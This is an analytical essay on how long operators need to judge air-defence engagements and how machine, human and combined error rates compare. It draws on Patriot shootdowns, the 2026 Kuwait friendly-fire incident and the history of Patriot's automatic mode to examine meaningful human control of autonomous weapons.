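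The time a person needs is harder to estimate. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. It bases this mainly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. In less than about three seconds, drivers could not build even a minimal awareness of their surroundings, and their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds.

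Those studies are a reasonable guide to how long a person takes to notice and understand a simple scene. They are of little use for estimating how long it takes to identify an aircraft, which may require a radio call and a wait for the answer. On the notional ship, seven seconds is enough time to stop a plainly wrong engagement, such as one against the ship's own helicopter, but not to investigate a doubtful track.

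An operator may have time to press a button but not to judge whether to press it. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied accidents involving four of them. It concluded that speed and complexity had left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". The time a system allows is best compared with the time a judgement takes, because almost any system would seem to be under human control if the operator only needed time to press a button.

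ARI would exempt defences against incoming munitions, where the munition's speed limits the time to respond. But whether the exemption applies would depend on how the software classifies the target. In 2003 a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet. The system had identified the jet as an incoming missile, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, so an exemption for missile defence would have covered that engagement.

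### Ten tracks at once

When missiles approach at 300 m/s, the operator has 57 seconds to decide. Judging each missile takes 15 seconds, so a single missile leaves plenty of time. Ten arriving together would take 150 seconds. The operator would finish three decisions in time and the fourth about three seconds too late.

Four operators could handle the ten tracks if they divided them without overlap. With the faster missile, extra operators don't help, because judging even one track takes longer than the 7 seconds available.

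Spreading the arrivals out helps less than one would expect from the averages. If tracks appear at random, on average one every 20 seconds, and an operator takes 15 seconds over each, the operator is busy only three quarters of the time. But by the standard queueing formula, a new track waits an average of 22.5 seconds before the operator looks at it, and some tracks wait much longer.

Attackers plan raids to overload a ship's crew. Ousborne reported that French and Swedish manufacturers were already advertising ways to make anti-ship missiles arrive almost simultaneously, by controlling their thrust or routing them through waypoints. But a raid can also overload the ship's weapons. Many ships of the time had only a few fire-control channels, each of which guides an interceptor to its target. If a ship can guide only two interceptors at a time, automating identification just means that targets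 wait for a free channel instead of for the operator.

### Estimating workload before the ship exists

Designers can estimate these queues with a task-network model, a simulation built on a flow chart of the crew's work. An analyst lists each task, who does it, what must come before it, the range of times it could take, and how much it demands of the person's eyes, ears, hands and attention. The computer then runs the same raid many times with different task times. It records which tasks finish late and when someone has more to do at once than they can handle.

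The range matters more than the average. Suppose half of all tracks take the operator 5 seconds and half take 25. The average is still 15, so three tracks should take 45 seconds, which fits comfortably into 57. But in one raid out of eight, all three tracks will take 25 seconds each, for a total of 75, and a designer who used only the average would miss this.

In the thesis *A Human-Automation Interface Model to Guide Automation Design of System Functions*, Kennedy (2005) applied this method to the crew station of a planned fleet of US Army ground vehicles. The Army was promising that automation would take over many of the soldiers' tasks, but Kennedy, like Dekker and Woods, expected it to change the soldiers' work instead. Kennedy assigned a level of automation to each stage of the work, then used IMPRINT, the Army's task-network program, to compare the crew's workload under this design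 and the existing one.

Kennedy also warned readers not to overemphasise the statistical results, which is good advice for any such model. The task times are often experts' guesses, and a simulated operator will misread a screen only if an analyst has put that mistake in the model. These models are most useful for ruling out designs, because if a simulated crew falls behind without making any mistakes, a real crew will too.

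### One function, one threat

Having little time to decide about one threat does not justify automating the whole weapon. The ship that has 7 seconds for a fast missile has much longer for most aircraft. Suppose its radar detects a doubtful aircraft 150 km away, flying at 250 m/s, and the ship has to stop it 50 km out, before the aircraft can release a weapon. An interceptor averaging 500 m/s needs 100 seconds to reach that distance. That leaves nearly five minutes for judgement, enough to call the aircraft on the radio and check the airline schedule.

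The US Army divides the Patriot's work by how much time crews have to decide. According to Brookings, crews may engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but usually engage ballistic missiles in automatic mode.

Some decisions are both urgent and uncertain, as when a friendly jet flying low and fast is hard to identify and leaves a ship's crew only seconds to act. A person cannot identify the jet in that time, but that does not mean the software can identify it correctly. The crew may have to accept some risk of the ship being hit to avoid killing the pilot.

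Some responses also need less judgement than others. Ousborne called firing a missile "essentially irrevocable". When a hostile radar locks on, however, a crew can launch decoys without starting a fight. A designer might therefore automate the decoys and keep a person in charge of the missiles, even if both decisions allow the same amount of time.

A crew may have time to decide and still not use it. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired an Exocet missile at the American frigate *Stark* from 22.5 nautical miles. According to the naval history blog Station HYPO, the missile took about two minutes to arrive. A lookout saw the launch but mistook it for a distant surface contact. The lookout later reported an incoming missile, but nobody passed the report to the officer directing the defence, and the close-in gun was still on standby. More automatic detection and a louder alarm could have given that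 officer most of the two minutes. The case for automating the decision to fire is weaker, because nobody with the authority to fire knew there was a decision to make, so a shortage of time was not the problem.

### Deciding in advance

A person can make some decisions before a missile is launched. Ousborne recommended that operators use "preestablished doctrine" to set up the ship's response instead of reacting in real time. In the example, the captain might decide at noon that, from two until four o'clock, the software may fire without a person's approval at anything in a sector facing the hostile coast that is below 30 m and approaching faster than 600 m/s. The captain can spend an hour on this decision. The software then only has to check the time, sector, height and speed. An operator still decides whether to fire at slower missiles and aircraft.

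US Department of Defense policy relies on such advance decisions when it limits the time and area of an engagement. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, noted that the limit on area was new, since the original directive had limited only the duration. A checklist in the Naval Postgraduate School's *AVCL.3.1 riskElementType* includes the further question of whether lethal functions can stay disabled in peacetime until an accountable authority sends a verifiable signal to activate them.

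The drawback is that the captain gives permission based on a type of object and a forecast, without seeing the object that the ship will shoot at. If the forecast is wrong, the permission is wrong too. Patriot units went to Iraq in 2003 expecting heavy missile attacks, which called for a good deal of autonomy. Brookings recounts that there were few attacks and many friendly aircraft in the sky, and that the crews were not able to question the system's output. It is safer for permission to expire unless someone renews it, because people may forget to cancel a permission that has no end date.

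Deciding in advance can also remove a choice that leaders would later want. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (September 2026) describes a thought experiment by Horowitz about the Cuban missile crisis. Suppose the American ships blockading Cuba had carried weapons set to fire automatically at any Soviet ship that crossed the line. If Moscow believed this, it might have been more reluctant to send one. But Moscow could have thought the threat was a bluff, and a malfunction could have started the shooting. Speed is not much of a reason for such a rule, because a ship crosses a blockade line slowly enough for someone to wake the president.

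### Buying seconds

Designers can also give the operator more time. Raising the ship's radar from 20 m to 30 m extends its horizon by about 4 km, which adds 4.6 seconds against the faster missile. Ousborne described radar improvements that would cut the time to form a track from several seconds to less than one. Cutting the example's 6 seconds to 1 would give the operator 12 seconds instead of 7. An infrared sensor high on the mast could, in some conditions, nearly double the range at which the ship recognises a supersonic missile.

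A radar in the air would give far more time. Isegoria's post suggests carrying one on a long-endurance drone. From an altitude of 3,000 m, the horizon for a missile flying at 5 m is about 235 km away. Even if the radar couldn't detect such a small object until it was 100 km away, a person would have almost a minute and a half to make a judgement about the faster missile.

These improvements cost money, and an enemy can shoot down the drone or jam the radar. But until a navy has worked out what the improvements would cost, it has not shown that it must automate the decision, only perhaps that automating is cheaper.

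### The attacker's clock

An attacker who chooses when to strike is seldom under the same time limit. A planner who wants to destroy a bridge can study it for a week. Some targets move, such as the truck-mounted launchers Ousborne mentions, which fire and drive away, but these usually leave a person minutes rather than seconds to decide. Jamming can cut a drone off from its operator, but that is a different argument for autonomy, because the problem is then lost contact rather than a slow operator.

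Much of the time pressure in attack comes from the attacker's own software. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 feared AI would propose targets faster than people could check them. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets a day and a proper check takes ten minutes. Checking them all would take about 167 hours, which would require seven analysts working around the clock. A headquarters with only two such analysts can hire more, strike fewer targets or cut each check to under three minutes. Since no incoming missile limits its time, the headquarters does not have to shorten the checks.

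### When opponents are faster

Many military planners reply that they no longer have this choice because their opponents act too quickly. In August 2025 Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who leads US missile defence forces, said that drone swarms would soon be large enough to overwhelm existing defences. He wanted systems that could identify a threat and choose the interceptor themselves: "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to" (Defense One, *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*, 2025).

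Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made a similar case in March 2026 for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. He imagined having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that in September, senior military leaders also saw a key role for AI in Golden Dome's command system.

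Gainey's argument is sound but incomplete. A swarm leaves less time for each track, and the calculation for ten tracks shows how quickly one operator falls behind. But Gainey also said that more sensors, intelligence and people mattered more than AI, and each of these would give operators more time or divide the work among more people.

The 90 seconds Michael cites do not by themselves show that a person has too little time to decide. They are more than the 75 seconds the notional ship has after first detecting the slower missile, and whether a person can use any of them depends on how long the interceptor takes to arrive. Michael's better reasons for automation are that a person might be unable to tell a warhead from a decoy by eye, and that a mistaken shot in space would probably harm nobody. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, reports that Michael wanted AI to recognise decoys and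 choose the weapon. Automating those two functions still leaves open who authorises the shot.

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, described the race more broadly in its January AI strategy, declaring that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". These statements are about how quickly the military adopts AI. An army could buy new software every month and still give its crews a full minute to decide, so the strategy is not evidence of how long any weapon gives a person to decide.

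In a duel, an opponent that decides faster leaves a person less time to decide. Suppose two armed drones meet, and either can destroy the other with one shot. If one fires after a second and the other waits ten seconds for a person's approval, the drone that waits loses. Each side then has a reason to remove its operator because the other might. ARI concedes that its five-second minimum would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems that engage at machine speed, and would let commanders waive it.

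However, a military can risk a drone more readily than a crew. Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses argues, in Brookings' account, that unmanned systems should accept more danger and move closer to identify a target before firing. This works if a military can accept losing some drones, but works badly if it loses every duel or if the drone is protecting people. The race for speed is therefore hardest to resist in open battle between machines, where a mistaken shot is also least likely to kill a bystander. Over a town, giving an operator ten seconds to decide may mean losing a drone, but it may also prevent a mistaken shot that kills a family.

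## Comparing the errors of people, machines and the two together

The other main argument for more autonomy is that a crew can decide wrongly even with a full minute to decide. People tire, panic and misidentify things, so if a machine makes fewer mistakes, the machine should decide.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the best-known defender of this reliability argument, which he set out in a 2010 article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*. He expected machines to respect the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when the target is uncertain. It feels no fear or anger, and it can combine data from many sensors faster than a person can. Engineers can also build it without the human habit of distorting new information to fit expectations, which Arkin called "scenario fulfillment".

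The usual example of that habit is the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. Crew members who expected an attack reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computer recorded it climbing.

Some of these advantages are smaller in air defence. A machine that defends a ship cannot hold fire without risking the crew. Software cannot panic, but a person sets the threshold at which it fires, and a commander who lowers that threshold after a difficult night gets much the same result as a nervous gunner.

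Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes the sort of mistake Arkin had in mind but draws the opposite conclusion. In 2009 Ramos's platoon of US Army Rangers was 20 hours into a firefight in the Afghan mountains. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and the snipers and a machine-gun team both reported movement. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded.

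Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But Ramos would not let a machine make the decision in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and Ramos believes AI structurally lacks the judgement needed to tell these apart. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is less clutter.

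Measurement can settle whether software misinterprets a street scene more often than exhausted soldiers do, regardless of whether the software can be said to "judge". Ramos is also too optimistic about identifying aircraft. They are easy to detect in the sky, but it can be very hard to tell whose they are, and armed forces keep shooting down their own side's jets.

### What recognition tests have found

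The reliability argument depends on error rates, but militaries publish few of them. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time. The figure for Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme, was about 60 percent, and it fell below 30 percent in snow.

In 2021, Air Force general Daniel Simpson described an earlier test to Defense One. An experimental program did well with images of a single missile from an oblique angle. With images of several missiles from nearly overhead, it was right perhaps 25 percent of the time, and Simpson called it "confidently wrong".

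Both results are old for this field, and current software would very probably do better on the same images. They are still a useful warning about test conditions, because a change in the weather or camera angle alone ruined the software's performance. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher quoted by Brookings, expects this problem to last because a battlefield will always vary more than the data engineers use to build and check a system.

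A figure like 84 percent also does not measure how often the same people, or the same software, would mistake a tractor for a tank, which a commander has to know.

### Missed targets and false engagements

A person or machine that sorts tracks can fail to flag a hostile one, which may let a missile through, or flag a harmless one as hostile, which may kill a friendly pilot or the passengers on an airliner. The false engagement rate measures only the second kind of error, as the share of non-targets that the system, alone or with its crew, would attack.

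Recognition software usually gives each object a score and flags those above a threshold. With a lower threshold, it flags more of the hostile objects but also more of the harmless ones, so a manufacturer can improve either error rate by letting the other get worse. A buyer needs both rates, measured at the same threshold.

Even both figures together don't show how far to trust an alarm. Suppose a radar picks up 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile. The software catches 99 percent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

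- 99 percent of 10 hostile tracks gives 9.9 true alarms.
- 1 percent of 990 harmless tracks gives 9.9 false alarms.

The software classifies 99 percent of tracks correctly, but half of its alarms are false. Since 990 of the 1,000 tracks are harmless, software that never flagged anything would also classify 99 percent correctly, which makes accuracy close to useless as a measure here.

The result depends on the base rate, which is the share of tracks that are hostile to begin with. The table applies the same software at different base rates.

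| Hostile tracks in 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that a flagged track is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 495 | 5 | 99% |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 92% |
| **10** | **9.9** | **9.9** | **50%** |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 9% |

On a peacetime patrol near a busy air route, the software would be wrong about nine alarms in ten, even though nearly all its alarms would be correct in a trial with equal numbers of hostile and friendly targets.

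The Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003 faced a far lower base rate than any in the table. According to a Defense Science Board task force cited by Brookings, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriots might have had to counter in the first 30 days of combat, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. Software that wrongly flagged 1 percent of those sorties would have raised about 410 false alarms, compared with nine actual attacks.

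The real batteries did far better than that. In 41,000 sorties, they shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. The rate per encounter was higher, because many sorties never came near a Patriot. The losses were also high relative to the threat, which was at most nine missile attacks. To expect fewer than one such loss in 41,000 sorties, an army would need a false engagement rate below about 0.0024 percent, and demonstrating that rate would take an enormous number of trials.

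### Adding a person

Suppose an officer reviews every alarm before the ship fires and rejects 90 percent of the false ones. The officer then approves about one of the 9.9 false alarms. The false engagement rate for the software and officer together is 0.1 percent, a tenth of the rate for the software alone.

That calculation assumes the officer has the same chance of catching every false alarm, whatever caused it. Suppose instead that 80 percent of the false alarms come from bad data that the officer also relies on, such as a swapped track or a faulty IFF receiver. The officer's screen shows the same wrong information, so the officer catches only 10 percent of these and still catches 90 percent of the others:

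- Of 7.9 false alarms from shared bad data, 7.1 get through.
- Of 2.0 false alarms from other causes, 0.2 get through.

About seven false engagements remain instead of one. The officer is as skilled and attentive as before, but now catches 26 percent of false alarms instead of 90 percent.

Training would barely help, because 7.1 false alarms would still get through even if the officer learned to catch every one that did not come from shared data. If the officer instead got a separate source of information, such as a radio or a second radar of a different type, and could catch half of the false alarms that did come from shared data, the number would fall to 4.2.

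The value of a human check depends on its independence, meaning that the person's mistakes do not fall on the same tracks as the machine's. The person also needs some skill, because an officer who tossed a coin would be perfectly independent but would reject half of the real missiles.

In the two Patriot shootdowns, the human check on the computer failed for different reasons. The crew that fired on the Tornado had little information with which to contradict the computer, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and it could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. A second radio might have helped. It probably would not have helped in the F/A-18 shootdown, where Brookings quotes a finding that the operator approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny" of the information available, a familiar result of trusting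 machines too much.

### What the check costs

The officer will also reject some real threats, say 10 percent of the true alarms. An officer working without the software would make errors at the same rates across all 1,000 tracks, missing 10 percent of the hostile ones and attacking 10 percent of the rest. The arrangements compare as follows.

| Who decides | Hostile tracks engaged, of 10 | Hostile tracks missed | Harmless tracks engaged, of 990 |
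|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 9.0 | 1.0 | 99 |
| Software alone | 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Software, then an independent officer | 8.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Software, then an officer who shares its bad data | 8.9 | 1.1 | 7.3 |

The reliability argument compares the officer alone with the software alone. On these numbers the software is much more reliable, but that doesn't show that it should decide alone. Although the officer's false engagement rate is ten times the software's, an independent check by the officer removes nine tenths of the software's false engagements. Defenders of the argument have to show that the software alone does better than the two together, which is much harder than showing that it does better than a person alone.

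The combination misses about one more hostile track than the software would alone. For each extra miss, the ship avoids about nine false engagements if the officer is independent, but fewer than three if the officer shares the software's bad data. Whether either ratio is acceptable depends on what the tracks are. A ship that fails to fire at a missile may still have decoys and a close-in gun, but nobody can call back an interceptor that is about to hit an airliner. For a ship on its last layer of defence against a missile with a nuclear warhead, avoiding even nine false engagements might not justify one extra miss.

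Instead of relying on an officer, engineers could raise the software's threshold. Suppose the software then wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of harmless tracks and catches 90 percent of hostile ones. The ship would engage nine hostile tracks and one harmless one, about the same result as with the independent officer, without using any of the time budget. Anyone arguing for keeping a person therefore has to show an advantage over stricter software.

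A stricter threshold removes only false alarms with low scores. When a friendly jet carries the wrong label or the software meets an unfamiliar camera angle, the score can be high even though the identification is wrong, as in the Air Force test. Catching such an error requires information from outside the system, which could come from a person or from a second sensor with separately written software. The independent check doesn't have to be human to reduce errors, although there are also reasons besides error rates for wanting an accountable person.

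### The Kuwait shootdown

The war with Iran has provided evidence about the errors people make. At about seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived.

US Central Command (CENTCOM) runs American operations in the region. Its first statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and mentioned that Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time. Many people took "air defenses" to mean a ground battery, and a Patriot was suspected early on.

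The attribution soon changed. TWZ, a military news site, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. On 3 March, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* gave a similar account from people familiar with the incident. In June, The Aviationist's *F-15E Pilot Downed Over Iran Had Also Survived Kuwaiti Friendly Fire Shootdown* (2026) repeated the most specific version, in which an unnamed US official told the *Journal* that one F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles. A second official said this happened soon after several Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace.

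Kuwait accepted responsibility and both countries opened investigations, according to the Washington Examiner's *F-15 pilot shot down over Iran was downed in Kuwait month prior* (2026). By early December neither country appeared to have published a final finding. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three F-15Es as lost to friendly fire and gives no cause. It lists only one F-15E destroyed by the enemy, over Iran. The account that a single pilot was responsible for the three losses still depends on unnamed officials and a video that nobody has authenticated.

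If that account is right, the shootdown is hard to explain. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot on air defence first interrogates the other aircraft's transponder and, if there is no friendly reply, identifies it by eye. Even an aircraft that does not reply is not a target unless it shows hostile intent. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, Newdick (2026) considers the video probably genuine. It shows the aircraft within visual range of each other.

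A pilot who wrongly decides that a formation is hostile can fire three missiles because of that one mistake. Newdick finds it highly improbable that a pilot would make the same mistake three times at such close range. That would be true if the mistakes were independent, since a one-in-a-hundred chance of each would make the chance of all three one in a million. Looking again may not correct the first mistake, either. In 1994 two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq after a visual identification, killing 26 people.

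Whether a machine would have held fire depends on why the pilot fired, and that finding is missing. If the pilot misread the shape of the jets, perhaps taking them for Iranian MiG-29s, good image recognition might well have prevented the shots. If a ground controller directed the pilot onto the wrong aircraft, a possibility that a former F/A-18 pilot raised with Newdick and thought barely plausible, an autonomous fighter taking its targets from the same controller could have made the same error. If the IFF failed, the result would depend on how the machine was programmed to treat an aircraft that didn't reply. Some have wondered whether the pilot fired on an ally deliberately, which would not be an identification error, but Newdick finds that hard to believe.

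So the shootdown is much stronger evidence for the reliability argument's premise, that trained people can make terrible mistakes, than for its conclusion. It is equally weak as a warning about machines, though New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treated it as one while acknowledging that the cause might not come to light soon.

The incident also does not give a human error rate, because nobody has published how many friendly aircraft Kuwaiti pilots and crews encountered without firing on them.

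There have been other such cases. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and CENTCOM's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says* (Gordon, 2026) cites people familiar with the incident, who said that the other aircraft was probably also an F-16 and that both were defending ships and US forces from Iranian missiles and drones. The pilot survived. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet directly and that a full investigation is under way. Two years earlier, during operations against the Houthis in Yemen, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy F/A-18 that was about to land on its own carrier.

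In all three cases the people who fired had been dealing with missiles or drones. An attack raises the base rate of hostile tracks, so it is reasonable for crews to believe an alarm more readily. But a wave of drones mostly raises the share of hostile tracks among small, slow objects. It is much weaker evidence that a fighter jet is hostile, and crews under attack may not make this distinction. Software could use a separate base rate for each kind of object, which is one of the better arguments for giving it a part in identification.

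### The same mistake across a fleet

An average error rate also doesn't show how errors cluster. Suppose 100 ships each meet one harmless aircraft of a new type. If each crew has an independent 1 percent chance of attacking it, there will be one mistaken attack on average, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in a million.

Now suppose the ships run identical software and fire without human approval, and there is a 1 percent chance that the software mistakes the new type for a missile. The expected number of mistaken attacks is still one, but now there is a 99 percent chance of none and a 1 percent chance of 100.

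For most purposes the second distribution is worse. Governments can apologise for one mistaken attack, tragic as it is, but 100 in a night could look like the start of a war. The navy might also have to switch off the software on every ship at once, while the ships still needed it. An enemy who discovered which shapes or signals fooled one copy could use them against all the others.

A large advantage of identical software is that once engineers find a fault, a single correction can remove it from every ship, whereas a navy has to retrain crews one at a time and then train their replacements.

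The two fatal Patriot shootdowns may show how a common fault appears in service. In both cases the computer mistook a friendly jet for an incoming missile. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss listed the way Patriot classified targets among the causes.

Defenders of autonomy can reply that people's errors are not independent either. Crews train under the same doctrine, load the same IFF codes and read the same intelligence. If a bulletin wrongly lists the new aircraft as an enemy type, most of the 100 crews may fire. Ramos recalls that before the mistaken order in Afghanistan, "every input I had pointed in the same direction." The snipers and the machine-gun team seemed to confirm the radio intercepts independently, but if they already knew that the enemy was supposed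 to be closing in, they may have been partly repeating that information.

A larger group can go wrong in the same way. In August 2021, an American strike cell in Qatar mistook Zamarai Ahmadi, an aid worker in Kabul, for a threat and followed the car he was driving. The resulting strike killed ten civilians. Roque reported in *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* that the Air Force's inspector general found a flawed interpretation of the intelligence but no violation of law. The cell had several people in it, but they did not act as independent checks on one another.

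The reply is correct, and planners should not treat the judgments of 100 crews as independent. But it is a weaker argument for machines than it may seem, because software that replaces a crew usually relies on the same IFF replies, databases and target lists. Errors in that shared data will affect the software too, and every copy will also have any faults in the code. Copies on different ships will not always fail together, since their radars track an aircraft from different angles and in different weather. Even so, the errors of identical machines will generally be more closely correlated than those of the crews they replace.

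A navy could reduce the problem by running differently built software on different ships, but it would have to develop and maintain more than one program. It could also put two programs on the same ship and require them to agree before the ship fires. If both learned from the same set of images, though, they might give the same wrong answer.

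## Writing the requirements and finding the hazards

A weapon's designers settle most of what its crew can see, change or stop before the crew first uses it. They do this in the requirements, the written list of what the system must do, which a contractor then builds to. The requirement "Engage ballistic missiles automatically" is short and easy to test, but it does not specify what a person can do once an engagement has begun.

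### Why early choices matter so much

Armed forces have usually bought software by the waterfall method. Officials write the requirements, then the contractor designs, codes, tests and delivers the system, in that order. Operators mostly don't use it until the final tests, when too little time and money remain to change the basic design. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) traces several well-known military accidents to this process, including some that the first inquiries blamed on the crew.

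Operators who arrive that late cannot stop a confusing design from entering service. In 2017 the crew of the American destroyer *John S. McCain* became confused about which station controlled the propellers, and the ship hit a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The Navy had modernised the ship's controls without consulting its own human-factors engineers. Crews it surveyed afterwards overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls to the touch screens they had been given.

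Developers who rarely talk to operators also misjudge how they will use a system. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's computer became less precise the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but did not rush it out because they doubted anyone would run the computer that long without restarting it.

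Even a known fault can go uncorrected. An Army psychologist who tested an early Patriot console told Ding that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army sent the console to the troops anyway because it had already paid for it.

Ding also cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions are made in the concept stage, before detailed design. In the notes, Ding traces this figure to a 2012 book by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and a 1984 report on buying aircraft, so it probably describes an era when aircraft contained far less software. It is also a share of decisions, not accidents, and the 10 to 30 percent made later could still cause most of the deaths. The figure is a good reason to start safety work at the concept stage, but it does not show how many accidents that would prevent.

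### Two rival explanations

Scholars of military accidents have mostly argued over two other theories. In his theory of normal accidents, Charles Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, so the people on the spot need freedom to work out what is happening. In a tightly coupled system, each event sets off the next so quickly that someone at the centre has to have control, but an organisation can't fully combine central control with that freedom.

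Other researchers reply that some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. They call these high-reliability organisations, and their usual examples are aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines and air traffic control. These organisations defer to whoever knows most about the problem, study their failures and let authority move up or down as the situation requires.

Each theory suggests a different remedy. Perrow's implies simplifying the weapon or doing without it, while the second implies improving the unit that operates it. Ding objects that both older theories concentrate on what happens after a system enters service, and would change how the military buys software.

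Ding uses Dhahran as an example against both normal accident theory and high-reliability theory. The cause was well understood, so the accident was not "normal" in Perrow's sense, and in Ding's view a better-run Army could not have prevented it either. That second claim is too strong, because a standing order to restart the computer at intervals would have prevented the loss of precision, and a high-reliability organisation is supposed to be good at getting such instructions to its crews.

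### An automatic mode from a nuclear missile shield

The Patriot's history is a better test of the three theories because a witness followed the system for decades. Hawley, the psychologist who tested the touchy console, works for the US Army Research Laboratory and first dealt with the Patriot in the late 1970s. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is his insider's account of that history.

Patriot's semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, was a small advance on Hawk, an earlier Army missile system. Its automatic mode, which fires unless an operator stops it, was a large jump. When Hawley asked an engineer at the main contractor where the logic for the automatic mode came from, the engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard.

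Safeguard, the first American defence against ballistic missiles to enter service, operated briefly in the 1970s. It was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once someone gave permission to begin, the computer fought most of the battle. This division of work was sensible because hardly anything harmless flies at that altitude, a wasted interceptor matters little compared with a nuclear explosion, and nobody would have had time to consider each warhead.

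Patriot works much lower, among airliners and friendly jets. Tracks there are easier to misclassify, and a mistaken shot can kill an allied crew, but operators often have time to check an ordinary aircraft. Hawley calls Patriot's logic "brittle", meaning that it handles clear cases well but is unreliable in unusual or ambiguous ones. Operators could do little to compensate because automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few "decision leverage points", places where a person could influence an engagement while the computer ran the rest.

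Some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal way of fighting. Early studies by Hawley and colleagues suggested that the mode was unsuitable against conventional aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it advised units not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because it was already available from Safeguard and might be useful in a Cold War emergency.

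Upgrades that began in 1988 had given Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. When Iraq fired Scuds during the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed automatic mode to engage them in time. Experts still dispute how many Scuds Patriot stopped. Anecdotal reports also describe near misses with friendly aircraft, which Hawley attributes to errors in classifying tracks.

The Army returned very confident in the system and kept using it in automatic mode. It also cut crew training and put less experienced people at the consoles. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of trouble and argued the point with the people who developed the system and its training, but he did not persuade them.

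### How "ready" came to mean "fire"

A Patriot battery shot down a Tornado jet on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, killing both people aboard. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, so the rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. According to the British inquiry, which Ding quotes, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Testers had found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for such missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or mentioned it in training.

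Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and its pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but ordered the launchers kept on standby. The computer could still decide to engage a target, but no interceptor would launch until a launcher was set back to ready.

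About a week after the F-16 incident, the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding writes that this probably happens when Patriot radars close to each other follow the same aircraft and their pulses produce a false trajectory. That explanation rests partly on what an outside physicist called an informed guess.

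The tactical director, the officer who coordinated the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant for the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and the computer already had a target, so once the launchers left standby, the first available one fired.

The interceptor flew to where the missile should have been and switched on its own seeker. In Hawley's account, it found an American F/A-18 instead of a missile and killed the pilot. In the shorter version, the computer mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. If Hawley is right, software that was better at recognising aircraft might not have saved the pilot, because the missile trajectory didn't belong to any real object.

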